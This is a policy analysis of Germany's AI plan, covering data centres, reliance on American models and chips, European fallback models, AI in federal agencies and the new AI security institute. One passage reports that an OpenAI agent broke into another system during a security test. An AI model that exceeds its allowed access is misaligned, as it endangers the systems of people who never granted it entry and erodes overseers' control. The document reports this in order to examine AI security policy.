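Energy efficiency is also in dispute. In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, Burtscher (2026) accuses the government of loosening the rules to please large technology companies. The government says it is tightening the limit on power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computers. The German average of 1.43 means cooling and other overheads add 43 per cent to the computers' energy use. A tighter limit would reduce those overheads but would not stop the computers from using more power, and the government plans no measures aimed solely at that. It also wants more "practical" rules on waste heat, because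 some sites have no heating network nearby. This exception is reasonable for existing data centres but less so for new ones, whose owners can still choose where to build.

### German soil, American technology

American companies are behind many of the new projects, according to Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026). Ownership is often hard to determine, because more than half of the German market is operators that rent out space for other companies' computers. A German firm may own the building while an American cloud company owns the servers and supplies the software.

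Computing capacity in Germany still has advantages. The operator must follow German law, the connections are short, and nobody can move the building abroad in a crisis. Kilian Wagner of Bitkom argues that companies will use digital services in any case, so the only choice is where the data centres are. If they are abroad, Germany becomes more dependent.

Wagner is right about that comparison, but location offers little protection against a foreign government that pressures the provider. The German government itself notes that the big non-European cloud companies are also subject to home-country laws that apply abroad. A provider can block a customer's account wherever the servers are, as the case of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor suggests.

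A ban on chip exports would work more slowly. Chips already in Germany would continue to run, but their owners could not easily replace them or add more. The risk is especially high until 2030, because companies have yet to buy most of the chips for the quadrupling. A German owner, such as Schwarz at Lübbenau, offers only partial protection. Schwarz runs its own cloud service, so no American company could simply switch that off, but for now the Group has hardly any alternative to American AI chips.

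The government plans to accept foreign investment while building up European suppliers. It says investors from outside the EU are welcome, and in October it agreed on closer cooperation with Nvidia. It also wants common European criteria for a "sovereign" cloud, easier public purchasing of European services, and binding rules on how much European technology goes into data centres. This aim is more modest than Merz's wish to control the whole supply chain, and more realistic for 2030.

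Much of that answer depends on a planned EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, through which the government hoped to introduce these rules. Yet the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie lists this law among those that the AI Nation plan mentions barely or not at all. The target sets no minimum for European ownership or technology, so an American-owned data centre with American chips and software counts as much towards it as the one in Lübbenau.

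## Access to foreign AI models and the building of European ones

German data centres are useful to German companies only if there are good models to run in them, and the leading models come from the United States and China. The government doesn't expect to change this soon, but a July news report, *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026), described its hope that European models would establish themselves in the long term.

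The plan therefore has four tracks for AI models, by the count of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. The table shows what each would involve and what Germany would gain from it.

| Track | What Germany would do | With whom | What it would have in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | Secure "sovereign" access to the most capable models in the world | In practice, American developers | The best tools available, still made and updated abroad |
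| Fallback models | Support capable general-purpose models from friendly countries | European companies and partners such as France and Canada | A weaker model to switch to in an emergency |
| Industrial models | Develop specialised models for sectors where German firms have unusual data | Manufacturers, research institutes and, since October, Nvidia | Products that foreign rivals would find hard to copy |
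| New designs | Fund research on alternative AI and chip architectures | Research groups and start-ups | Possibly a lead in the next generation of AI, possibly nothing |

### The American order of June 2026

In mid-June 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would deny all foreign users access to its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had ordered it to do so for reasons of national security. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, presents the case as proof that access to AI is a matter of national security as well as economic autonomy.

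These two models are particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities, which can help companies repair their systems but can also help attackers break into them. If German companies lose access while an attacker has a comparable tool, they will learn of their weaknesses too late. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt had this kind of danger in mind when he said that a country that did not help shape the technology could soon be "among the victims".

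The order applied to foreigners in general, so being an ally of the United States was no protection. Because it came from a government, a German customer could not have avoided it by paying more or staying on good terms with Anthropic. But it covered only the company's top models. Future restrictions may well be similar, leaving Germany with AI that works but is weaker than what American companies use. Even a short interruption is serious for a firm that has built a product on one model.

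### What "sovereign access" could mean

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie suspects that the term "sovereign access" changes little except the framing. The criticism is fair if the government ends up with ordinary supply contracts. Stronger arrangements exist, and they differ mainly in who controls the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

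If the customer has only a contract, the developer keeps the weights and answers the customer's requests over the internet. A large customer such as the German state could negotiate fixed prices, reserved capacity, a ban on training with its data and long notice before the developer retires a model. But a contract cannot override an order from the US government. Suppliers' terms usually let them suspend a service when the law requires it, so a German customer cut off in June might not have had a claim for damages.

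Hosting the model in a German data centre would keep confidential documents in the country, but an American operator could still cut off its customers, as with cloud services. A German company would be safer running the model on its own machines under licence. The developer would probably still encrypt the weights or make the software check regularly for a valid licence, because it would lose its most valuable asset if a copy leaked.

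The strongest arrangement is for Germany, or a trustee both sides accept, to hold a usable copy of the model's weights that it could run if supply stopped. Companies already do something similar when they deposit the source code of important software with a third party in case the supplier goes bankrupt. With such a copy, German users could have kept working in June.

An American developer would probably not agree to this without a great deal of money and Washington's permission. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but largely exempted Germany and other close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later. After the order of June 2026, Germany can't count on a similar exemption from future controls.

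A copy in custody would stop improving on the day of the cut-off. That would hardly matter for drafting letters, but a model for finding security holes could fall behind the attackers' tools within months. Germany would also need the chips to run the copy and engineers who know how to operate it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model for free. Nobody can take a downloaded copy back, though the developer may decide not to publish the next version. The most capable models are closed, so a user who insists on this degree of control has to accept a weaker model.

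A cheaper precaution is to make it easy to switch between models. *Digitale Souveränität und große Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, a study published by the digital ministry, examines the federal administration's options for doing so. If an agency builds its software to work with several models, it can replace one supplier without rebuilding the rest. But switching from one American company to another would not help if the US government restricted all of them at once.

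Despite these risks, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) makes a serious argument for putting access first. A group of experts wrote the paper without company or government funding, and they consider guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. Europe could buy that access or build its own frontier models, but the experts concentrate on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

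*Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), an agency report carried by the Austrian magazine *trend*, covers what is very probably the same strategy. In it, however, the experts warn that the EU could become "irrevocably" dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals, and they call for decisive action before the end of 2026.

Guaranteed access is hard to secure. A foreign government's promise is most reliable when breaking it would hurt that government, and Germany alone has little to threaten with. Europe as a whole has more leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the largest supplier of the advanced machines that print circuits onto chips, and it depends on German firms for mirrors and lasers. Withholding those machines would be drastic and could also harm Europe's own supply of chips. Still, Germany would do better to negotiate access jointly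 with its neighbours than alone.

### Fallback models from Europe and Canada

In case access fails anyway, the ministries want European companies to develop capable models of their own, together with partner countries that share Germany's values. France and Canada are natural choices because each is home to a company that builds general language models, Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. France and Germany have also backed a project by Mistral and the German software company SAP for public administration.

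Germany's own AI companies mostly don't compete with the large American language models. Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) named five innovative German companies to Kaufmann: Black Forest Labs, Langdock, Codesphere, Aleph Alpha and Neura Robotics. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Neura makes robots, and Langdock gives businesses access to other developers' models. Aleph Alpha once wanted to compete with the American models but moved away from that goal in 2024. Germany would therefore have few fallback options without partners abroad.

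Mistral is the company best placed to supply a European model. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised about 1.7 billion euros (about 2 billion dollars) at a valuation of nearly 12 billion euros. ASML bought 11 per cent of the company. The money raised was less than 1 per cent of what private investors put into AI in the United States that year. Bernhard Rohleder, the head of Bitkom, told DW that "a great deal can be achieved" with 12 billion euros, but that figure is Mistral's valuation, which it cannot spend.

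So Mistral is unlikely to overtake the American leaders soon, but Kuhn doesn't think this is the key question. He thinks a European supplier can compete on control over data and infrastructure, transparency and compliance with the law. That is mostly right for a fallback, which has to be available when the other models are not and good enough for the work. A model that trails the leaders by a year can summarise files and help programmers well enough. It would be a poor substitute for Mythos 5 in searching for security holes, the use that most worried Dobrindt.

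The German research institute DFKI and its French counterpart Inria agreed to set up a joint AI centre, with offices in both countries from July 2026 and work beginning by the end of the year. A German research consortium has developed Soofi S, a language model that companies can run on their own hardware. *AI made in Germany* (2026), an article on the government-backed site deutschland.de, presents the model as a way to protect data and depend less on American providers.

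Soofi stands for "Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models". In October the Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comment, still expected the project to publish an open-source model "soon". The center also described Europe as well behind in AI development. An open German model would be a valuable fallback even if it were mediocre, because no foreign supplier could withdraw it. How much of the daily work it could take over depends on its quality.

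Cyron and Jitsev want Europe to go further and build open frontier models. Their article, *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own, open frontier models*, is on the website of the Helmholtz Association of research centres. Cost is the obstacle, but such models would solve the access problem better than any contract could, because European users would have the weights and the people who know how to improve them.

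### Money and chips for frontier labs

The government does have a programme for new European frontier labs. SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is running a 125-million-euro competition called Next Frontier AI. As is usual in SPRIND's competitions, teams receive money in stages, and a jury decides after each stage which teams continue. This is a sensible way to spend public money on uncertain ideas, because a team that makes no progress loses its funding early.

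The sum is small for frontier AI. ATHENE, the national research centre for applied cybersecurity, estimated in 2025 or earlier that training one large base model costs between 30 million and several hundred million euros. SPRIND's whole budget would pay for a single training run in the lower half of that range. If three teams shared all of it equally, each would get about 42 million euros, but the finalists will get less because some of the money goes to teams that drop out. That is enough to test a new method and convince private investors, but not to compete with the leading labs at full scale.

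The competition fits a target in a May 2026 leaflet from the research ministry (BMFTR), which wanted at least three European frontier labs. These labs should research new types of model, AI agents and more efficient training, and develop their own models. The November plan is worded more loosely. According to Grams IT, Germany should be *involved* in at least three European frontier labs by 2030. Depending on how the ministries define involvement, a minority stake in a Paris laboratory or a research partnership could be enough.

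"Frontier lab" also needs a definition. Having three organisations whose models are among the best in the world by 2030 would be an extraordinary success, whereas SPRIND could produce three well-funded start-ups with promising new methods more or less by itself.

Computing power sets another limit. Fox and colleagues estimated how much Germany would need by the end of 2028 under different ambitions:

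| Ambition | Chips, counted as Nvidia H100s | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas | 850,000 | 0.8 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 3.4 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas and train German frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 gigawatts |

Training frontier models thus adds 2.5 gigawatts, more than the total of just under 2 gigawatts that the government wants for AI in 2030. By this estimate, the plan does not provide enough capacity for German frontier models, or even for using AI everywhere. The estimate rests on assumptions that more efficient chips or training methods would change, and European developers can also train their models in France or Scandinavia. Still, the gap is so large that the government either does not intend to train frontier models in Germany or has set its computing target too low to do so.

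The government's calls for speed also conflict somewhat with its timetable. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger urged Europe to build its own AI industry faster after an OpenAI agent broke into another system during a security test in July, according to *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. Yet in the same month the government hoped for European models only in the long term. The EU's AI envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesandter* (2026), dated 30 November. Four weeks earlier, the German ministries had called the same period decisive. A competition that is still selecting teams can hardly produce a frontier model in that time.

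### Industrial models and the agreement with Nvidia

The ministries are more confident about AI for industry. On 19 October 2026, two weeks before the plan came out, the economy and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia in Berlin. EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) describes the declaration's aim as joint work on models for "physical AI", AI that controls robots and other machines.

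The government separately announced specialised, open models for industry. Developers would build these on two families of Nvidia models: Nemotron, which works mainly with language, and Cosmos, which simulates how objects move and behave to help train robots. Plattform Industrie 4.0 is supposed to help bring the results to smaller companies.

A declaration of intent commits its signatories to little, and the public announcements gave no budget or delivery date. The introduction to *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert statements, mentions reports of an investment of at least 100 million and at most several hundred million euros to bring Nvidia chips to Germany. Siemens and Deutsche Telekom were expected to take part. If each chip, including its share of the server, costs very roughly 40,000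 euros, 100 million euros would buy about 2,500 chips and 900 million about 22,500. Both numbers are below the minimum for the smallest planned EU gigafactory.

Nvidia also plans to invest in four German start-ups: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. It disclosed no amounts but counts the investments towards a commitment of nearly 10 billion dollars across Europe. The company can afford to give its models away and still gain from the arrangement, because customers need chips to run the models and Nvidia designs them to work well on its own chips.

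Germany's case for building European models rests on its industrial data. The *Moonshot Innovation Brief* from Fraunhofer, an applied-research organisation, argues that this data could make the country the world leader in industrial AI by 2030. American labs trained their language models largely on internet text, which almost anyone can access. Some German manufacturers have spent decades collecting measurements from equipment such as milling machines and chemical plants. These records are not on the internet, and a foreign competitor could not easily obtain them. Fraunhofer wants "AI and data factories" that combine the data with models, expertise, computing power and capital.

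One example of the possible benefit is Siemens' factory in Erlangen, where the company is testing AI applications linked to Nvidia. Siemens estimates that digital simulations could cut the work engineers do to get a new circuit board ready for production by up to 85 per cent, and that AI-assisted planning could lower costs by up to 20 per cent. These are upper limits, and Siemens sells industrial software, so other factories should expect less. Still, the estimates suggest why a manufacturer might care more about a good model of its production line than about a better chatbot.

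Owning data doesn't guarantee being able to train a model on them. The records are spread across thousands of companies and machines, in different formats, and many firms regard them as trade secrets. According to Nvidia, Merz urged companies at the October event to let AI systems use their data, which suggests they were not already willing. The promise that companies will keep control of their data may persuade some, but it also makes it harder to combine the data in one model that serves a whole industry.

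Specialised models do not remove the need for general ones. EFI distinguishes foundation models, the base technology, from specialised models for particular uses. Developers often make specialised models by training an existing foundation model further, as the government now wants to do with Nvidia's. Because Nvidia's models are open, German companies could keep running and adapting them if the partnership ended, but they would still need Nvidia or another foreign supplier for better base models and the chips to run them. General models may also become good enough at industrial tasks to make some specialised ones unnecessary.

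Even so, many of Germany's advisers prefer this approach. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, writes in his collection with colleagues that he would put less effort into ever larger language models and more into efficient models and applications where Germany has advantages. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, competition over larger models will not alone decide Germany's success in AI. The European Commission moved in this direction with its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, energy and other sectors. Germany's industrial models could therefore find partners and customers across the EU.

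The research ministry's target for this track is modest by comparison. The BMFTR leaflet called for developers to successfully complete at least three AI systems for specific fields. These could be useful without making Germany the world leader Fraunhofer envisions. The full Hightech Agenda Deutschland roadmap aims more broadly to substantially increase the number of AI products from Germany, which manufacturers would be more likely to notice.

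### Research that might overtake today's models

Under the last track, the ministries want to fund research on alternative designs for AI and for chips, in the hope of "leapfrogging" the leaders. Today's leading models need enormous numbers of chips, which favours the countries and companies with the most capital. A method that achieved the same results with a tenth of the computing power would weaken that advantage.

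One German precedent is latent diffusion, a method of generating images that Björn Ommer's research group, now at LMU Munich, helped to develop. The model works on a compressed version of the picture and turns it into a full image only at the end, so it needs far less computing power than one that processes every pixel throughout. The method became the basis of Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, and former members of the group later founded Black Forest Labs.

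The precedent is more encouraging about research than about keeping the lead. Researchers usually publish their methods, and competitors with more chips can adopt a good one within months. If a German laboratory found a much better way to train language models, American companies could use it at a larger scale or hire its inventors. Germany would benefit in the long run only if a domestic company grew quickly enough to exploit the head start, which again requires capital and computing power.

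Chips are harder to copy but take longer to develop. Glauner sees opportunities for German suppliers of embedded AI chips, which sit inside a machine or vehicle instead of in a data centre. These would suit German industry and need not compete directly with Nvidia's most powerful products. But they would not help to train a frontier model, so success with them would strengthen the industrial track more than the fallback.

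### Whether the European tracks are a fig leaf

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie fears that the three European tracks could merely make the government feel better about continuing to depend on foreign AI. The Nvidia declaration gives this fear some support, because it belongs to the track that is supposed to build on Germany's own strengths, but the chips and base models are American.

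Ommer defends the cooperation as a necessary bridge. He argues that a country that refuses the best available chips for the sake of independence will also lose the chance to develop its own AI systems. His priority is that Germany controls the operation, data and use of the infrastructure while it develops alternatives. He adds that frontier language models need far more resources for training, everyday operation and security than models for other kinds of data. Glauner agrees that doing without Nvidia is currently unrealistic, but he warns against confusing the partnership with sovereignty and considers a nine-figure sum too small.

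Rohleder's definition of sovereignty leads to a similar mixture. He told Kaufmann that a country is digitally sovereign if it has substantial abilities in key technologies and can decide independently where to buy the rest. By that standard, Germany may use American models as long as it could also choose others. In June, users of Fable 5 had no equally good alternative outside the United States, and the order would have mattered much less if they had.

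A mixed approach seems to be the only realistic one for the next few years. Relying on American models alone would leave Germany exposed to the next order, and giving them up now would immediately put its companies at a disadvantage. But this argument supports a plan that is only a fig leaf as well as it supports a serious one, because under either plan German offices and companies will mostly be using American models in 2027.

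Whether the government buys European models in the meantime matters at least as much as funding, which the Zentrum proposes as the main test. Rohleder wants the state to act as an "anchor customer" for AI companies. A fallback that nobody uses in normal times will not work in an emergency, because staff won't know it, software won't be compatible with it, and its developer may have gone out of business for lack of customers. If federal agencies ran even a fifth of their routine AI work on European models, they would find the weaknesses early and give the developers a steady income to pay for fixing them.

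## AI in federal agencies and the AI security institute

The plan aims for 90 per cent of federal agencies to use AI by 2030. In the Pforzheimer Zeitung, dpa describes the target as agencies using AI to help with core tasks. If that is required, the target is much harder to meet.

An agency's core tasks are the ones it exists to do, such as examining inventions at the patent office or deciding on asylum applications at the migration office. Every agency also pays invoices, hires people and writes emails, and AI for that work is easy to buy because companies need it too. For their core tasks, many agencies will need software for work that no company does, and mistakes in that work can leave someone without a patent or a residence permit.

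Even with this condition, an agency with thousands of employees would count toward the target if only one department used AI for a core task. The target also leaves out the municipal offices most people deal with, which issue passports and pay out many benefits. Grams IT notes that the plan's targets do not bind the states or municipalities, although the government needs their help to meet them.

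### What agencies already use

The available figure for current AI use comes from Left party members of parliament, who cite more than 200 applications in ministries and their agencies, based on a 2024 inquiry. It appears in the questions printed with the government's reply, Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* (2025). The number has very probably grown since, but it gives little indication of how many agencies use AI, since a few large ones could account for most of the applications.

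In the reply, the government says it cannot give complete information on all its AI projects because so many research and pilot projects now involve AI. It also withholds most details about the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces, even in classified form. One reason it gives is that an opponent who knew which data an intelligence service buys for its AI could falsify them beforehand. That is a fair reason to keep methods secret, but if these agencies are part of the 90 per cent, nobody outside the government can check the result. A separate figure for the civilian agencies would mostly solve this.

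In their coalition agreement, the parties call for more AI in areas including tax administration, the courts and services for families. The interior ministry has also drafted laws that would let the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office use AI in investigations and train it on real data. The Left party objects that the government already uses AI without systematically weighing the risks and has not adopted the system of risk classes that several expert bodies recommended.

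Since 2017 the migration office has used software that estimates which Arabic dialect an asylum seeker speaks, as a clue to where the person comes from. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes, and the software lists the most likely dialects with a percentage for each. The office put the error rate at about 20 per cent at first and about 15 per cent later.

Even with an error rate of 15 per cent, most of the software's warnings could be wrong. Suppose 100 applicants say they are Syrian and 95 are telling the truth. The software would wrongly cast doubt on about 14 of the 95 and correctly on about 4 of the other 5, so more than three quarters of the people under suspicion would be honest. An official who trusts the percentage, instead of treating the result as one weak clue among several, may reject someone with a good claim. The application would count towards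 the 90 per cent target however the official used the result.

### The project with France, Mistral and SAP

Some new applications may come from a joint project with France. In November 2025 the two governments said they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP to make public administration more efficient and less dependent on foreign technology (*France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE*, BMDS, 2025). David Amiel, the French minister for the civil service, said that over 80 per cent of the digital tools "we rely on" came from outside Europe or were under outside control.

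The project has four parts. The companies would supply a common system with built-in AI for French and German authorities' accounts, purchasing and other internal records. They would automate financial work such as sorting invoices and checking accounts. They would also develop AI agents, some to help civil servants with drafting and budget planning and others to tell citizens whether they qualify for a service and help them with the forms. Finally, joint laboratories would develop further uses and train staff.

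For most agencies, the first two parts are back-office work. An agency could fully adopt both and still miss the target as dpa words it, but an agent that checks whether someone qualifies for a benefit would count. Starting with invoices is still sensible, because the work doesn't need the world's best model and an accountant can usually spot and correct a mistake before it harms anyone. Starting there would also give Mistral a steady public customer, which a European fallback model needs.

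Ministers from both countries are to chair a board that steers the project, and other European suppliers can join. The four partners were to sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and financing by mid-2026. Authorities would then introduce selected applications between 2026 and 2030.

It is unclear whether the partners signed the agreement on time. Neither dpa nor Hesse mentions it in reporting on the plan, but both reports are short, so the omission is weak evidence of a delay. The date matters because the agreement is supposed to settle who pays, and agencies can hardly plan around an application without knowing that. If an application arrived in 2029, they would have only about a year to introduce it before the 90 per cent target falls due.

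### A new institute with borrowed staff

The plan's main safety measure is the expansion of the AI security institute, which was two months old when the plan came out. Germany had endorsed the idea of such institutes at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to create one until 8 June 2026. By then nine other countries had one, according to Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). The German institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, as dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported.

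*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's first phase as "virtual". The institute draws on existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is responsible for cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act in Germany. The BSI examines cyber risks and the Network Agency covers safety more broadly, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The digital and interior ministries share responsibility, though Bitkom had wanted one ministry clearly in charge to save time on coordination.

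The institute is to test advanced models, analyse what they mean for security and advise the government. It should also examine laws for use in a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. By the launch, the digital ministry was also citing recent AI incidents and a growing risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop a system.

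The institute has no regulatory powers, so it cannot force a company to hand over a model or keep a dangerous one off the market. Its influence depends on ministers acting on its findings. In a second phase, the government wants to give it more capacity and have it cover more subjects, including the opportunities that advanced AI offers.

The plan commits all ministries to that expansion. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie considers this commitment the only new element, because the government had already announced the institute. The center worries that the institute could remain just a name and a few posts at the BSI, merged only formally.

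The launch gives some grounds for that worry. The announcement included neither a budget nor a number of posts, and the two ministries had not answered a question about them when *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) appeared a day later. The draft federal budget for 2027 would raise the BSI's specialist spending by 58.4 million euros to 153.7 million, which Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) takes as a sign of the agency's growing duties. But the budget line does not show how much of the increase, if any, is for testing AI models.

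Borrowing staff was a reasonable way to begin. The BSI already employs people who understand cyberattacks, and a new organisation would have needed months to hire its first team. The arrangement becomes a problem if those people have to test models on top of their old jobs. A director, permanent posts and a separate budget line would be better evidence of expansion than another statement of support from the ministries.

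### How it compares with the British institute

Participants in the German debate repeatedly cite the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, as the model. The table uses figures from Bitkom and from Pralle and colleagues.

| | German institute | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026 | 2023 |
| Staff | No figure at launch; draws on two existing agencies | More than 250 |
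| Annual budget | No figure at launch | 66 million pounds, or about 76 million euros |
| Computing power | No allocation announced at launch | Priority access to state computing resources |
| Unreleased models | No access announced at launch | Voluntary access from leading developers |
| Regulatory powers | None | None |

Bitkom wants at least 100 million euros for the German institute's first two years and at least 75 million a year after that. Its annual budget would start at about two thirds of the British institute's and then roughly match it. Bitkom also wants the government to release the money only as the institute hires leading experts. That condition is sensible because a generous budget would achieve little if the staff could not keep up with the developers.

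Hiring researchers will be hard because Germany generally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. The British institute can pay more than the rest of the civil service, and it recruited its first researchers within eleven weeks, with personal help from the prime minister. Pralle and colleagues suggest turning the German institute into a state-owned company on the model of SPRIND, the innovation agency. A special law lets SPRIND make its own exceptions to the pay rule and carry over 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. The institute would need a similar law, because becoming a company would not by itself give it these freedoms. In July the government still could not say which legal form it would choose.

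The institute's permanent location is also undecided. It is based in Berlin for the first phase, but Saarland and Bavaria campaigned to host it, and Saarland offered to pay its rent for a time. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute has to advise ministries at short notice, sometimes on classified matters. A long contest between the states would make recruitment even harder, since few specialists will accept a job without knowing which city it is in.

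### Getting hold of the models

The German institute can test published models much as any customer can, and it can download open-weight ones. Access before release is more valuable, because a government that learns of a dangerous ability early has time to protect its networks. Developers give Britain's institute this access voluntarily, partly because they benefit from its expertise, but the German institute still has to build a reputation for such expertise.

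The institute's structure may discourage developers from showing it unreleased models, because they may fear that the Network Agency will use what it learns to ask the European Commission to take action against them. Pralle and colleagues propose that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and keep confidential details about developers to itself. That would work for an independent institute, but it is much harder while the two agencies provide the institute's core, because the part of each agency that belongs to the institute would have to keep those details from the rest.

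The US government could also block access. Its June 2026 order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's top two models, and according to Bitkom's *Make AGI preparedness a national priority*, the company responded by shutting both down for a time. Unless a future order exempted German government testers, they would lose access just when their government most needed to know what the models could do. Germany would then depend on whatever its partners abroad were willing to share.

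### Human control and public participation

According to Hesse's summary of the plan, the government wants AI to be safe and under human control. For an agency, this means that officials can understand and overrule what the software recommends. Since 2017, German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions only where a law permits them and the official would have had no discretion. This limit does little when an official formally decides but in practice approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's AI Act contains rules on human oversight for such cases, but the plan hardly mentions that law.

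Very capable AI poses a different control problem because it might act in ways that its developer did not intend and could not easily stop. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said at the institute's launch that AI must remain controllable. The institute can look for warning signs and study safeguards, but companies abroad decide how to build and release the leading models. Germany will influence those decisions mostly through the EU and through cooperation with other institutes.

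Wildberger gave safety a lower priority at the digital summit. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, he divided the German debate into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No". In its paraphrase, Team Yes believes that Germany has to speed up now to have the chance to deal with everything else later. The Zentrum replies that Team No may simply be asking which direction the country should accelerate in, and whether society should set limits from the start. This is a fair reply because, although some safeguards are easy to add later, an agency that has rebuilt its procedures around a faulty system will find it hard to go back.

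Public participation is one of the plan's fields of action, but the German term, *Teilhabe*, can mean either having a say in decisions or sharing in the benefits. The target for 80 per cent of people to use AI in everyday life fits the second meaning. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts towards the target but has no say in how the migration office uses AI. The institute is supposed to share its security findings with companies and civil society, which would help people judge the risks but would not give them a say in decisions.

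### Bitkom's call to prepare for human-level AI

In July 2026, while the task force was at work, Bitkom published its paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bitkom thinks AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and wants the government to make preparing for it a national priority.

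The paper cites a survey of several thousand AI researchers, published in early 2024, in which the median respondent saw a 25 per cent chance of AGI by the early 2030s and a 50 per cent chance by the 2040s. In July 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by early 2033. Bitkom also cites the research organisation METR, which measures the length, in human working time, of software tasks that leading models can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (a little over threefold a year), but has doubled about every three months since 2024 (sixteenfold a year).

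The survey deserves the least weight, because it is the oldest of the three and progress has repeatedly surprised the researchers who took part. METR's trend is more recent, but it mainly describes programming, where developers can check a model's work automatically. Together, the survey and METR's trend make the earliest date in Bitkom's range look cautious, and they certainly justify planning for the possibility.

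Five of Bitkom's six demands would benefit its members whether or not AGI arrives. They concern data centres, venture capital, access to data, public spending and procurement, and skilled workers. Bitkom argues that only a country with its own AI industry will be able to use AGI on its own terms, and that the measures have the advantage of being useful in other scenarios too. Both points are reasonable, but they make much of the paper read like a general programme for the industry.

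The sixth demand, more expertise inside the government, is closest to actual preparation. An estimated 150 or more people in the British government work solely on AI policy, not counting the technical staff at the country's institute. Bitkom believes this is several times the German number. It wants more such posts in the ministries and a well-funded institute.

Bitkom also found no sign of a government plan for highly disruptive AI. It asked the task force or a similar body to take on the large strategic questions, with first steps before the end of 2026. The task force met that deadline with a plan that covers much of the economic programme, but neither dpa nor Hesse reports that it contains a scenario for human-level AI. The ministries' targets suit a technology that spreads gradually through offices and factories. If the earlier forecasts are right, AGI could arrive at about the time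 the government hopes 55 per cent of smaller companies will be using any AI. The share of agencies with one AI application would then hardly matter, and ministers would need answers on employment, tax revenue and control of the systems themselves.

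## What the plan costs and who pays

In the AI Nation plan, the ministries set aside no money for the planned AI security institute, frontier labs or industrial models. Menhard (2026), in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, quotes the reservation that Politico singled out, under which the plan's measures, targets and indicators are not a basis for funding decisions and do not prejudge current or future budget negotiations. A ministry therefore can't demand money from the finance ministry just because its project is in the plan.

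### Who decides about federal money

Under the German constitution, the Bundestag sets the federal budget by law. The finance ministry, led by Vice-Chancellor Lars Klingbeil, first negotiates a draft with the other ministries. The cabinet usually adopts the draft in summer, and the Bundestag's budget committee revises it in autumn before the final vote. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, can object, but the Bundestag can overrule it.

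The other ministers can't easily overrule Klingbeil. If the cabinet approves a measure with financial consequences against his vote, he can object. The measure then stands only if a majority of all ministers, including the chancellor, approve it in a second vote.

A plan that runs to 2030 also needs money over several years. A ministry can sign a contract in 2027 with payments due in 2029 only if the Bundestag has authorised the later payments. The budget lists these authorisations separately, and they would be better evidence of serious funding than a large sum for one year.

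The reservation is weak evidence that the government doesn't want to pay. Papers that several ministries agree on usually contain one, and the coalition agreement also makes all its measures subject to funding. Without the reservation, each ministry could present the paper to Klingbeil as proof that the government had already approved its projects. He would therefore have had to settle the cost of every measure before agreeing to the text, and the task force would hardly have finished in four months.

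The lack of cost estimates is more worrying. Ministries can estimate what a measure would cost and leave the decision to parliament. In its 2018 AI strategy, an earlier government gave a figure of about 3 billion euros by 2025, which it raised to 5 billion in 2020.

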